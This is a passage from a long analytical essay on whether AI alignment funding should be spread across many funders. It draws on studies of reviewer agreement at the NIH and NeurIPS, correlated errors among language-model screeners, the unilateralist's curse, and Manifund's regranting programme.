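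Real applicants differ in quality, and that alone produces more systemic rejection than the baseline. In the running example, each screen rejects 72% of all applicants (40% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones), so the baseline for ten screens is 0.72¹⁰, or 3.7%. Even if the screens' errors are fully independent, all ten will reject 8.6% of applicants, more than twice the baseline. Only about one in 4,000 of those rejected by all ten is good, so in this case the excess is a sign that the screens are working.

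The excess in the pymetrics data could have the same innocent cause, or the games could be repeatedly giving the same people inaccurate scores. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. Some of the correlation must still be shared error, though nobody knows how much, because a headache on the day of the games would affect every application that reused the results. The nearest equivalent in grantmaking would be several funders relying on one old reference or the same summary of a proposal.

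### Language models as screeners

Using different software only partly prevents evaluators from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

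These tests have answer keys, so they measure shared errors and not just shared decisions. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of those ratings with their own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This figure is less certain because it assumes that the researchers' ratings were correct.

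They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with one shared model but far more than with independent choices.

That 20% includes people who should have been excluded. Kim and colleagues note that the measure doesn't account for how well each résumé fitted the job, and that excluding clearly unsuitable people may be fine. Random choice also looks better on this measure than it should, because it gives interviews to people who can't do the work.

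Another simulation did take quality into account, using 30 of the résumés and 15 jobs that the researchers had rated by hand. Each firm could hire one person. Firms hired the best applicants least reliably when they all used the same model. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. These models' errors were more similar than those of a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

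The newest models in the hiring simulations date from 2024, and current ones would assess résumés more accurately. But the more accurate models in the study also made more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect progress alone to make their errors independent.

### How far human reviewers agree

Human reviewers disagree much more. For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 people experienced in reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, and divided them into four panels. The panels assessed overlapping subsets of 25 cancer research applications. As at the NIH, three reviewers on a panel scored each application in advance, the panel discussed the better-scoring half, and every member then gave a final score.

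Pier and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before the meetings, agreement between reviewers on the same panel averaged 0.09. Discussion raised it to 0.67, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05 as each panel reached its own consensus.

One exchange suggests how this can happen. Three reviewers had each given an application a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chair said that the concerns were serious and that 4 was a very favorable score given those concerns. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately followed. That panel's final score was 50, while another panel gave the same application a 30, where lower is better. A third panel hadn't thought it worth discussing. The panels also disagreed about the application with the best average final score. Two dropped it without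 discussion, and the third loved it.

A second panel's decision was therefore nearly independent of the first's, so adding people to one panel is a poor substitute for using two if the members talk before they vote. Members of a panel may agree because they corrected one another's mistakes or because they deferred to whoever spoke first.

However, these 25 applications were unusually good. The NIH eventually funded all of them, nine only after they had been rejected and revised. The same group's 2018 analysis found no agreement at all among individual reviewers' ratings of the applications. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a researcher who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

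Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that we should expect a result of zero from such a narrow range. Across 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the correlation between two reviewers' preliminary scores for the same application was 0.34. Among only the top two thirds, it was zero. Reviewers could tell weak applications from the rest, but agreed much less about which of the others were best.

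A Norwegian study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found similar correlations, of 0.18 to 0.29, between single reviews in a set of 134,991 from four funders. Reviewers of the same gender or a similar age agreed only 1% or 2% more closely. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. A reviewer's general strictness or leniency explained just 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the application, reviewer, programme and funder together explained less than half of it. This is some reason to doubt that people with similar backgrounds must reach the same verdicts, though age and gender are poor proxies for worldview.

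*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among experts assessing applications to a large European fellowship scheme, even before they met to discuss them. Each proposal usually had three reviewers. The study suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close together even if they disagree about which proposals to fund.

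*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measures how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a funding line. They agreed on 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones. Still, an application that one reviewer puts above the line often falls below it for another.

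### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference where much technical AI research appears, has run the closest thing to a working polyarchy. In 2014 its organisers sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two committees, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers between the committees at random and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. They repeated the experiment in 2021 with a random 10% of papers, and didn't tell the committees which papers were duplicated.

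*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers in 2021. The conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions, and two committees accepting a quarter at random would have disagreed on about 37%. The correlation between their decisions was therefore about 0.4. If the organisers had run the process again, roughly half of the accepted papers would have changed, much as in 2014.

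A paper that one committee had rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 25% for a paper picked at random. Review by a second committee led to 92 additional acceptances. This raised the conference's acceptance rate only from 24.6% to 25.6%, because most papers had just one committee, but it raised the rate among papers with two by about ten percentage points.

The committees came from the same community, worked to the same instructions and had no contact about the papers, so they are a fair model of two like-minded funders who don't talk to each other. The comparison is poor when funders do talk, or when the community dismisses a researcher's whole approach.

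### A second opinion from a like-minded funder

Low agreement limits how much error two reviewers can share. At the NIH, two reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.34, which reflected both real quality and shared mistakes. Even if shared mistakes explained all of it, the correlation between the reviewers' errors could not have been higher than 0.34.

For reviewers who accept about half of applications, a correlation of 0.34 between scores corresponds to about 0.22 between yes-or-no decisions. In the running example, a second funder would then add about 0.087 per applicant, compared with 0.112 if its errors were fully independent. So if alignment grantmakers are as inconsistent as NIH reviewers, a second funder would provide more than three quarters of the benefit of a fully independent one, even if it shared the first's worldview, because most of the first funder's errors would be noise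 that the second didn't share.

This advantage shrinks as each funder consults more people. If r is the correlation between two reviewers, the correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of n reviewers is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If individual evaluators' scores correlate at r = 0.34, the average scores of two groups correlate at 0.61 for groups of three and 0.84 for groups of ten. Averaging reduces each person's noise and leaves what the groups have in common, whether good judgment or a shared prejudice. A like-minded second opinion is therefore most useful when the first came from one or two people, as it largely does at Coefficient Giving. Two funders with large panels from the same community would mostly reach the same decisions, unless discussion leads the panels to different conclusions, as it did in Pier and colleagues' experiment.

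A low average correlation can also conceal a small blind spot that all funders share. Suppose every funder rejects the same 5% of good applicants and judges the other 95% independently, and each funder accepts 60% of good applicants overall. The error correlation between two funders is then only 0.08. Five funders would still miss 5.6% of good applicants, nearly all of them from the blind spot, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The evidence on reviewers is therefore encouraging for applicants who were unlucky, but offers little to someone whose idea everyone in the field thinks is hopeless.

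### What became of rejected applicants

These experiments show that evaluators disagree, but not which of them was right. Finding that out requires tracking what later happened to the people and papers they rejected.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* compares reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 with later citations. Among accepted papers, scores had no correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. The paper concludes that the review process identified poor papers well but was poor at identifying good ones. This slightly favours funding projects that reviewers disagree about, because papers that were barely accepted were cited about as often as those with the highest scores. However, citations are a crude measure, and acceptance at a famous conference probably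 increases them.

Studies of near misses avoid part of that problem by comparing people just above and just below a funding cutoff, who should be about equally good. In 2019, Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang did this for junior scientists who had applied to the NIH. Those who narrowly missed had a more than 10% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system, but those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners. Weaker scientists may have been more likely to leave, which would raise the average performance of those who stayed, but the researchers concluded that this didn't explain the whole difference.

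Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found in 2018 that early-career researchers just above the funding cutoff in a Dutch programme received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it. They found no sign that better work with the first grant explained the gap. Part of the gap arose because the unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterwards.

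A grant on someone's record can sway the next evaluator, so a near-random decision by one funder can affect decisions at others even if the funders never communicate. A good researcher who gives up after one rejection is also never counted among those whom several funders rejected. A low rate of systemic rejection among persistent applicants could therefore hide a larger loss of good researchers.

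However, near-miss studies can't detect a blind spot that evaluators share. Applicants in a blind spot probably score far below the funding line, where there are no similar winners to compare them with.

### A test that alignment funders could run

Alignment funders could measure how correlated their errors are, and most of the work would be clerical. They would begin by matching applications for the same project across funds and recording when each fund decided and whether it knew of another fund's decision. They should exclude rejections made without judging the project, such as those due to a lack of staff time or a legal obstacle.

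The next step is to calculate the independence baseline, which is the number of applicants two funds would both reject if their decisions were independent. Suppose 300 people applied to both funds, and one fund rejected 80% of them and the other 70%. The baseline would be 56% of them, or 168 people. If both funds actually rejected 195, the correlation between their decisions would be about 0.5. The rejection rates should come from these 300 people, since people who apply to several funds may be better or worse than other applicants.

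This alone wouldn't show that the funds share mistakes, for the same reason that the pymetrics data didn't. Someone also has to find out which rejected projects were good. After two or three years, funders could check what the applicants had done and ask graders with different worldviews to assess the work without knowing who had funded it. But the rejected projects that went ahead will mostly be ones another funder liked, so they aren't a fair sample of all the rejected projects. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* has an even narrower sample, since it examines only the 227 of 2,063 applications that won funding.

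A better sample requires sending some applications to more than one evaluator. Hesselberg and colleagues write that sending the same applications to independent panels would be the most direct way to test them, but is usually too expensive. NeurIPS did this with only a tenth of its papers. Two alignment funds could each send the other a random tenth of their applications, judge them without seeing the other's decision, and fund any project that either approved. To learn about projects that both rejected, they could fund a few at random. That would be an uncomfortable use of a donor's money, but small grants might be enough to see whether an idea had promise.

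The main difficulty in measuring the error correlation is getting enough applications. With 100 good projects judged by two funds, the estimate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.2. If only one applicant in five is good, the funds would need 500 shared applications to get that many. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had about 200 proposals in 2026, so several funds would have to pool a few years of records. At least three funds would have to take part, because with only two, we couldn't tell whether they rejected the same good projects because those projects were hard to judge or because the funds shared a blind spot.

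No existing public data can replace this. The Norwegian reviews are on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, but the application numbers are anonymous, so no one can match an applicant across funders. Erosheva and colleagues used published review scores and have posted their code, and Kim and colleagues have released their code and data on language models. The pymetrics records are private, and the researchers' access to them ended in December 2025. For alignment, the public can see long lists of grants but no comparable lists of rejections.

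Rejected applicants have good reasons to want privacy, and US agencies have resisted releasing such records, but the funds wouldn't have to publish any names. Pymetrics' agreement with the researchers could serve as a model. It gave the researchers anonymous records and let the company remove confidential information from the paper, but not veto the findings. Lightcone Commons may be the easiest place to start because it already holds most of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications. Researchers could compare its decisions with any the older fund had made on the same applications, leaving out those that the same person judged twice.

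## What more funders cost in bad grants and duplicated work

Every new funder gives rejected applicants another chance, and most of them deserved to be rejected. In the running example, a second independent funder considers the 72 of every 100 applicants who were rejected, and 64 of those 72 are bad. Each further funder chooses from a pool with an even higher share of bad applicants.

### From one funder to five

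If each of n funders independently accepts a project with probability p, and applicants keep applying until someone accepts them, the project's chance of funding is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose each funder accepts 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, however many other funders there are. These are the results for 100 applicants.

| Number of funders | Good projects funded (of 20) | Bad projects funded (of 80) | Share of good projects among those the last funder sees | Value per applicant |
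|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 20% | 0.440 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 28.8 | 11% | 0.552 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 39.0 | 6% | 0.546 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 47.2 | 3% | 0.502 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 53.8 | 1.5% | 0.452 |

Five funders support 99% of the good applicants but also 67% of the bad ones, and together they are worth hardly more than one funder. The good projects run out first because each funder supports 60% of the remaining good projects and only 20% of the remaining bad ones. Per hundred applicants, the fifth funder adds about 0.3 good grants and 6.6 bad ones.

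Linch (2023), then an LTFF volunteer, warned new donors about this problem in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. When no grantmaker has supported a fairly well-known project, there is sometimes a reason. A new funder that assumes its applicants are as good as the first funder's could be badly wrong, unless it attracts people who haven't applied elsewhere.

Adding an nth funder is worthwhile only if

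αx1p1(1 − p1)ⁿ⁻¹ > (1 − α)x2p2(1 − p2)ⁿ⁻¹

In the example, this means x2, the loss from a bad grant, must be less than 3.75/2ⁿ⁻¹. The best number of funders is therefore very sensitive to that loss.

| Loss from a bad grant (x2) | Best number of funders | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.856 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the average bad project returns nothing (a loss of 1), the third funder is not quite worth having. It would be worth having if the average bad project returned 7% of its cost. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best number of funders rises when good projects are worth more, bad ones lose less or reviews are cheaper.

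### Wasted money and active harm

If a bad grant only wastes money, x2 is at most 1. It could be well below 1 for a grant that pays someone to move into alignment, since the project may train that person as a researcher even if it fails.

A reply to Linch, written from Manifund's point of view, compares such grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where an investor can accept 99 failures to avoid missing the next Facebook. If a good project in the example were worth 50 grants instead of five, the best number of funders would be six.

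But unlike an investment, which can lose only the money put into it, an alignment grant can do further harm. One LTFF grantmaker doubted that any project meant to improve the long-term future could have more than about a 60% or 70% chance of doing good overall. The grantmaker thought the most obvious danger was a project that advanced AI capabilities more than safety.

There are few documented cases of harm, and people dispute the best-known ones, such as Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI and the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Alignment researchers helped to develop this method, which later helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how much it sped up the race to build stronger systems and how much it improved control over them. The clearest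 case of damage to the field's reputation is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which backed a large funder. That collapse is a reason to worry about depending on any one donor, as well as about bad grants.

Rare disasters could determine whether a second funder is worth adding. Suppose 1% of bad projects would each do damage worth 100 grants, and funders approve them as often as other bad projects. The average loss from a bad grant is then worth two grants, and one funder is better than two. If each funder approved only 2% of the dangerous projects instead of 20%, a second funder would be worth adding until the damage from each reached about 700 grants. So it matters a great deal whether funders can recognise dangerous projects, even if they are mediocre judges of everything else.

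### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies what happens when any one of several well-meaning agents can take an action that affects everyone. It calls the resulting tendency to act too often the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

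In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with an independent random error. Each agent acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent takes a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

This is the formula for a polyarchy, except that each agent's chance of a false positive now depends on how harmful the action is. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1. One agent would take the action 16% of the time, but with four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many estimates, whereas a majority vote would depend on the middle one.

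More harmful actions are easier to recognise in this model. With five agents, the chance that someone takes the action falls from 58% at a value of −1 to 11% at −2 and less than 1% at −3. The drop is reassuring only if people can estimate large harms as precisely as small ones. If the standard deviation is 3 for an action worth −3, the chance is 58% again.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a reason to expect such large errors. There is little data on small chances of extreme harm, so estimates depend on people's theories and differ widely. Armstrong thinks the curse matters less where later checks exist. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests check for side effects. The curse matters more for extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong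 puts future AI in all three categories.

By this reasoning, disagreement among funders is less risky when a project is theoretical and other researchers will examine its results before anyone uses them. Funders have more reason for caution when a project would publish a method for making models more capable, since nobody can withdraw the method once it is public.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could share and discuss their evidence, though this takes time, may spread dangerous information and may not produce agreement. Without communicating, each agent could ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. When true values also vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 with two agents, or 1 with four.

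Agents could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing rules, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. Scientists at their Asilomar conference the following year agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

A veto creates the opposite bias. If any one funder could block a project, the funder with the most pessimistic estimate would decide, and too few good projects would go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

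They also raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among the officials able to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that even if acting alone has done more good than harm, this may be because it offset excessive respect for authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* answers that the pressure to conform is still strong, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress in most areas.

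One comment on that post points out that if most people take their opinion from one guru, anyone who disagrees seems to be acting against a large majority, even though the majority amounts to one opinion. The same problem matters when funders share beliefs. A funder who wants to support a project that four others rejected should ask how many independent judgments those rejections represent, since there may be only one if all four relied on the same adviser.

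### The argument over centralised funding

In an April 2022 debate about effective altruism's grantmaking, MathiasKB (2022) complained in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* that about a dozen people with similar backgrounds and networks were giving away hundreds of millions of dollars. The post compared them to antivirus programs. Two programs that each detect 90% of viruses will together detect 99% if their errors are unrelated, but only 90% if they miss the same viruses.

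Stefan Schubert replied that more decentralised funding could let more harmful projects through because of the unilateralist's curse. He said the size of this risk would depend on the field and on how much the funders talked to each other. Michael Plant agreed that this was a reason against dispersing the money, but thought people should weigh it against the good projects that centralised funders miss, and he wasn't sure which problem was larger. Schubert said he had only wanted to add a consideration the post had left out.

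In the running example, the answer depends on whether a bad grant loses more than 1.875 times its cost. Nobody has measured that loss for alignment grants, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it exceeds that threshold.

Another participant, Ivy Mazzola, doubted that centralisation prevented much harm, because someone with a harmful but fashionable AI project could probably find a rich donor outside the movement. She wanted grantmakers to tell such applicants frankly why they thought the project was dangerous and offer them a conversation with an expert. Charles He defended having few grantmakers. He argued that the hardest decisions depend on private information about people, which is easier to exchange among three to five close colleagues than among a hundred. Sah and Stiglitz were less sure that a single organisation has this advantage, since information often changes as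 people pass it on, and people inside a bureaucracy can also have reasons not to share what they know.

MathiasKB accepted the point about the curse and suggested trying new kinds of funding outside hazardous areas. Others proposed keeping the number of AI safety grantmakers low but choosing people from different countries and academic backgrounds. This would make the grantmakers less alike without increasing the number who can act alone.

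In 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. A single program officer's uncertain decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and a scandal at a dominant funder could hurt the whole field. Lewars also doubted that one organisation could be good at both $100,000 and $100 million grants. He runs an advisory business and a small fund, and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

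Comparing two funders with one that has the same total budget avoids much of the problem of extra bad grants, because the second funder adds no money. The earlier comparison with a fixed number of grants supports Lewars's view, but the gain was only 1.2 extra good projects per hundred applicants.

His answer to the unilateralist's curse is less convincing. He expects fewer than fifteen large funders, and thinks a small number of professional organisations would be fairly safe from the curse. But if fifteen funders all kept the standards in the running example and considered every applicant, together they would fund 96% of the bad ones and produce a value of 0.228 per applicant, about half as much as one funder would. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, at least one of fifteen agents would take an action worth −1 more than 92% of the time.

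Lewars also says, incorrectly, that none of the remedies for the curse involves giving the decision to one person. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a rule under which only the tallest member of the group may act, and find that it removes most of the loss in their model. They dislike the rule because it does nothing about the tallest person's own mistakes, and Lewars makes a similar complaint about dominant funders. His better point is that several funders who compare assessments can talk one another out of a bad grant.

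### Raising the bar as funders multiply

Funders can change their standards when others join them. Sah and Stiglitz let each evaluator choose its own cut-off, knowing that some of its projects have already been rejected elsewhere. They find that two equally skilled evaluators are stricter in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy. In one version, where a good project gains as much as a bad one loses and fewer than half of the projects are good, each evaluator in the polyarchy sets its cut-off high enough to exclude every bad project, which also excludes many good ones.

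However, independent choices may not be best for the whole system. Sah and Stiglitz call the effect of one firm's cut-off on the other's results a selection externality. Suppose the funders in the running example score projects with normally distributed errors and support those above a cut-off. The table illustrates the externality by comparing three ways of setting that cut-off.

| Number of funders | Bar never changes | Each maximises the value of its own grants | Best common bar for the field |
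|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.524 | 0.554 |
| 3 | 0.546 | 0.525 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 0.502 | 0.517 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.509 | 0.645 |

Funders who care only about their own grants raise their standards as others join, but not by enough. A funder deciding on a borderline project ignores the chance that another funder would fund it if the first declined. Another funder is more likely to fund the project if it is good, so the field would often do better if the first funder declined.

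If the funders choose the bar that is best for the field, value keeps rising with every new funder, before counting the cost of reviews. The peak at two funders therefore comes from assuming that standards never change. With five funders, the best bar is so high that each accepts only 32% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Together they fund 86% of the good projects and 27% of the bad ones.

This remedy can backfire if the funders are less independent than they think. If all five use the five-funder bar but make identical decisions, they act as a single, very strict funder, worth 0.276 per applicant instead of the 0.481 possible with a lower bar. Before raising its bar because other funders exist, a funder needs to know how similar the funders' errors are and how many funders an applicant can reach.

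Funders might also do better if they set different bars for acceptance. In *Project evaluation and organizational form*, Gehrig, Regibeau and Rockett (2000) studied research and development projects that reduce a firm's costs, and allowed each screen's threshold to be set freely. Contrary to Sah and Stiglitz, they found that the better arrangement depends on how the chance of acceptance curves as project quality rises. In some cases the best thresholds differed between screens. A lenient small-grants fund alongside a strict large funder could therefore make sense, although their result doesn't establish this for alignment.

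### What funders should tell each other

Funders who share information can avoid some bad grants, but they risk adopting one another's mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a firm could use a separate rule for projects it knows another firm has rejected. A funder might reasonably want more evidence before supporting someone another funder has turned down. But if it treats every earlier rejection as decisive, rejected applicants get no second chance.

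In the example, if information from the first funder would prevent half of the second funder's bad grants, sharing it is worthwhile as long as it makes the second funder reject fewer than about 27% of the good projects it would otherwise have found. A report that an applicant faked results could easily meet this condition. A statement only that the first funder wasn't impressed might not, particularly if the project was unusual. Funders could get more of the benefit by forming their own opinions first, then comparing evidence before they pay.

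Sharing information about approved grants does less to make funders' errors alike, and it could prevent a lot of waste. If applicants apply to both funders at once, the two funders will both approve 10.4 projects per hundred applicants, nearly a quarter of all approved projects. If both then paid in full for work that needed only one grant, the duplicate grants would cost 0.104 per applicant, almost as much as the 0.112 that the second funder adds. In practice, a grantee could often use the extra money or return it. Lewars writes that grantmakers have sometimes funded the same organisation twice because they wrote large cheques without coordinating. A shared list of intended grants would prevent this without revealing whom anyone had rejected or why.

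Funders can also share a check for one kind of problem and decide everything else separately. EA Funds says in a comment in the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* that it asks the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team to review certain concerns about grants, while its own funds still do most of the evaluation. In the 2022 debate, one commenter proposed a central team that would remove clearly bad projects and let many people choose among the rest.

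Such a check could change the best number of funders. In the earlier case, where 1% of bad projects would each do damage worth 100 grants, one funder is worth 0.280 per applicant without a check and two are worth 0.264. With a shared check that stops 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly stops 2% of the others, one funder is worth 0.417 and two are worth 0.515. Applicants whom the check wrongly stops can't get funding anywhere, so it needs a narrow definition of danger and some way to appeal. Otherwise funders could come to share another blind spot, treating strange projects as too risky. Platforms that let nobody veto a grant reject this trade-off.

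### Staff, reviews and applicants' time

New funders need grantmakers, and experienced ones are scarce. Lewars expects new organisations to hire people away from existing ones and to make worse grants at first. Suppose a second funder hires half of the first one's staff, and each funder then accepts 55% of good projects and 25% of bad ones. Together they are worth about 0.45 per applicant, barely more than the original funder's 0.44. Hiring from outside the usual circles would put less strain on existing funders and might bring in different judgments, but the newcomers would need time to learn the field.

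Small funds also spend a larger share of their money on overheads. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work, and that a fund like the LTFF needs well over that amount each year to do its job. If two staff cost as much as two funded researchers, they would take a fifth of a $1 million budget but only 2% of a $10 million one. Each fund must also handle legal checks, payments and reporting, which a larger organisation or a shared host could do more cheaply.

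Whether another review is worth its cost depends on the size of the grant. When funders use the best common bar, adding a fifth funder is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 2.7% of a grant. That allows about $13,500 for a $500,000 grant, enough for a serious investigation, but only about $190 for a $7,000 grant. Several funders can therefore afford to investigate the same large proposals, while small-grant programmes need very quick reviews or a way to reuse one another's work.

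Applicants also spend time on applications, which doesn't appear in funders' budgets. With the original fixed standards, the second funder finds one additional good project for every 15 applications it receives, the third for every 28 and the fifth for every 108. If each application takes the applicant two days and the funder one, finding an additional good project takes 45 days of work at the second funder and about 325 at the fifth. People whose projects aren't good spend most of that time, but some of it comes from researchers who could have spent it on alignment. A common application form would spare them much of the repetition.

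## Regranting and shared evaluation platforms

A donor can get more opinions on a project without founding another organisation. Regranting divides a budget among individuals who each choose grants alone, and a shared platform lets many donors and evaluators work from the same applications. Both avoid most of the overheads of a new fund. How much independent judgment they add depends on who is deciding and what they hear from each other beforehand.

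### How a regrant gets made

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Donors can support the whole programme or a particular regrantor, or suggest a new one, and Manifund asks for 5% of donations towards its costs. Its staff choose most of the regrantors. Manifund says they look for people with good taste and either a supply of promising projects or the energy to find some. It also says five hours a month can be enough. Each budget is between $50,000 and $400,000, according to Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*.

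Regrantors can wait for proposals or go looking for them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Regrantors' grants appear on Manifund's site, often with the reasons for making them, and other regrantors can add money.

Manifund still has to approve the project, but it seems to do little second-guessing. Austin Chen, a co-founder, approved a project called AI Digest and separately chose to give it $10,000. Manifund has also paid for regrants that its own staff later listed as poor fits for the programme.

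Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects by June 2026, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant is about $15,000, far below what most large funders will consider.

The FTX Future Fund tried the same idea on a much larger scale in 2022. Its staff recruited more than a hundred people to recommend grants, and checked the recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. In June 2022 the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regranting accounted for most of the grants but less than half of the money. The regrantors could judge projects separately, but they all depended on money from one company, and when FTX collapsed that November, the fund couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised.

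Manifund's regrantors often support the same projects. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, twelve of the twenty best-funded projects had more than one regrantor. Those twelve got about $1.14 million of the $2.0 million that regrantors gave away. Five regrantors supported Forethought, for example, and four supported Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

Good projects should attract several backers, so this overlap doesn't show that the regrantors share mistakes. But some backers had much the same information. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla, who both work at the AI Futures Project, gave $70,000 of the $80,000 that one project received for research on how AI systems might bargain without communicating. Larsen had asked several trusted people about the team, and all of them were positive. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to a young research group in Sydney, wrote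 that colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion of it. Opinions like these spread through conversation, so regrantors with separate budgets may still not judge projects independently.

### The regrants that Manifund likes and dislikes

Manifund's favourite grants include one of $7,200 that Becker made in October 2023. It paid for five weeks of research by Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. According to Manifund, Long had been unsure whether to ask for even a desk and access to AI models. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

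This is the best example of a regrantor finding someone whom other funders might have missed. Many institutional funders don't make grants this small. Good Ventures also declined to fund the topic in 2024, so a researcher who depended on the largest donor could have been left without funding. But Long's work is about the moral status of AI systems, not alignment. Longview and Macroscopic also later supported Eleos, so not every large funder shared the objection.

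ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, is a similar case. It was running on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it about $37,000. Becker thought philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. If so, the regrantors corrected a mistake that several funders shared. Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving have since supported ChinaTalk too.

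Other favourites are less relevant. Three regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, but Manifund finds this grant less exciting because Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had already given Apollo about $2 million.

Richardson, who works at Manifund, also describes some regrants that fitted the programme badly:

| Regrant | Amount | Richardson's main objections |
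|---|---|---|
| A new benchmark by Epoch AI, which studies AI progress | $200,000 | Confidential, large, and might speed up AI capabilities |
| AI Frontiers, a publication of the Center for AI Safety | $250,000 | The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the center |
| SaferAI, a French group working on risk management | $100,000 | Growing too fast for an inexperienced leadership |

The benchmark shows the risk of letting one person approve a grant. Richardson thinks that such benchmarks may give AI companies something to train on, and that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. If that's right, the harm would fall on everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. The confidentiality also made it hard for others to notice a mistake.

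SaferAI may deserve more credit. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, pointed out that the group couldn't take Coefficient's money, which greatly limited its other options. A regrantor is useful to a group in that position. Richardson's reservations may still be sound, though Richardson held them with low confidence and didn't know the team.

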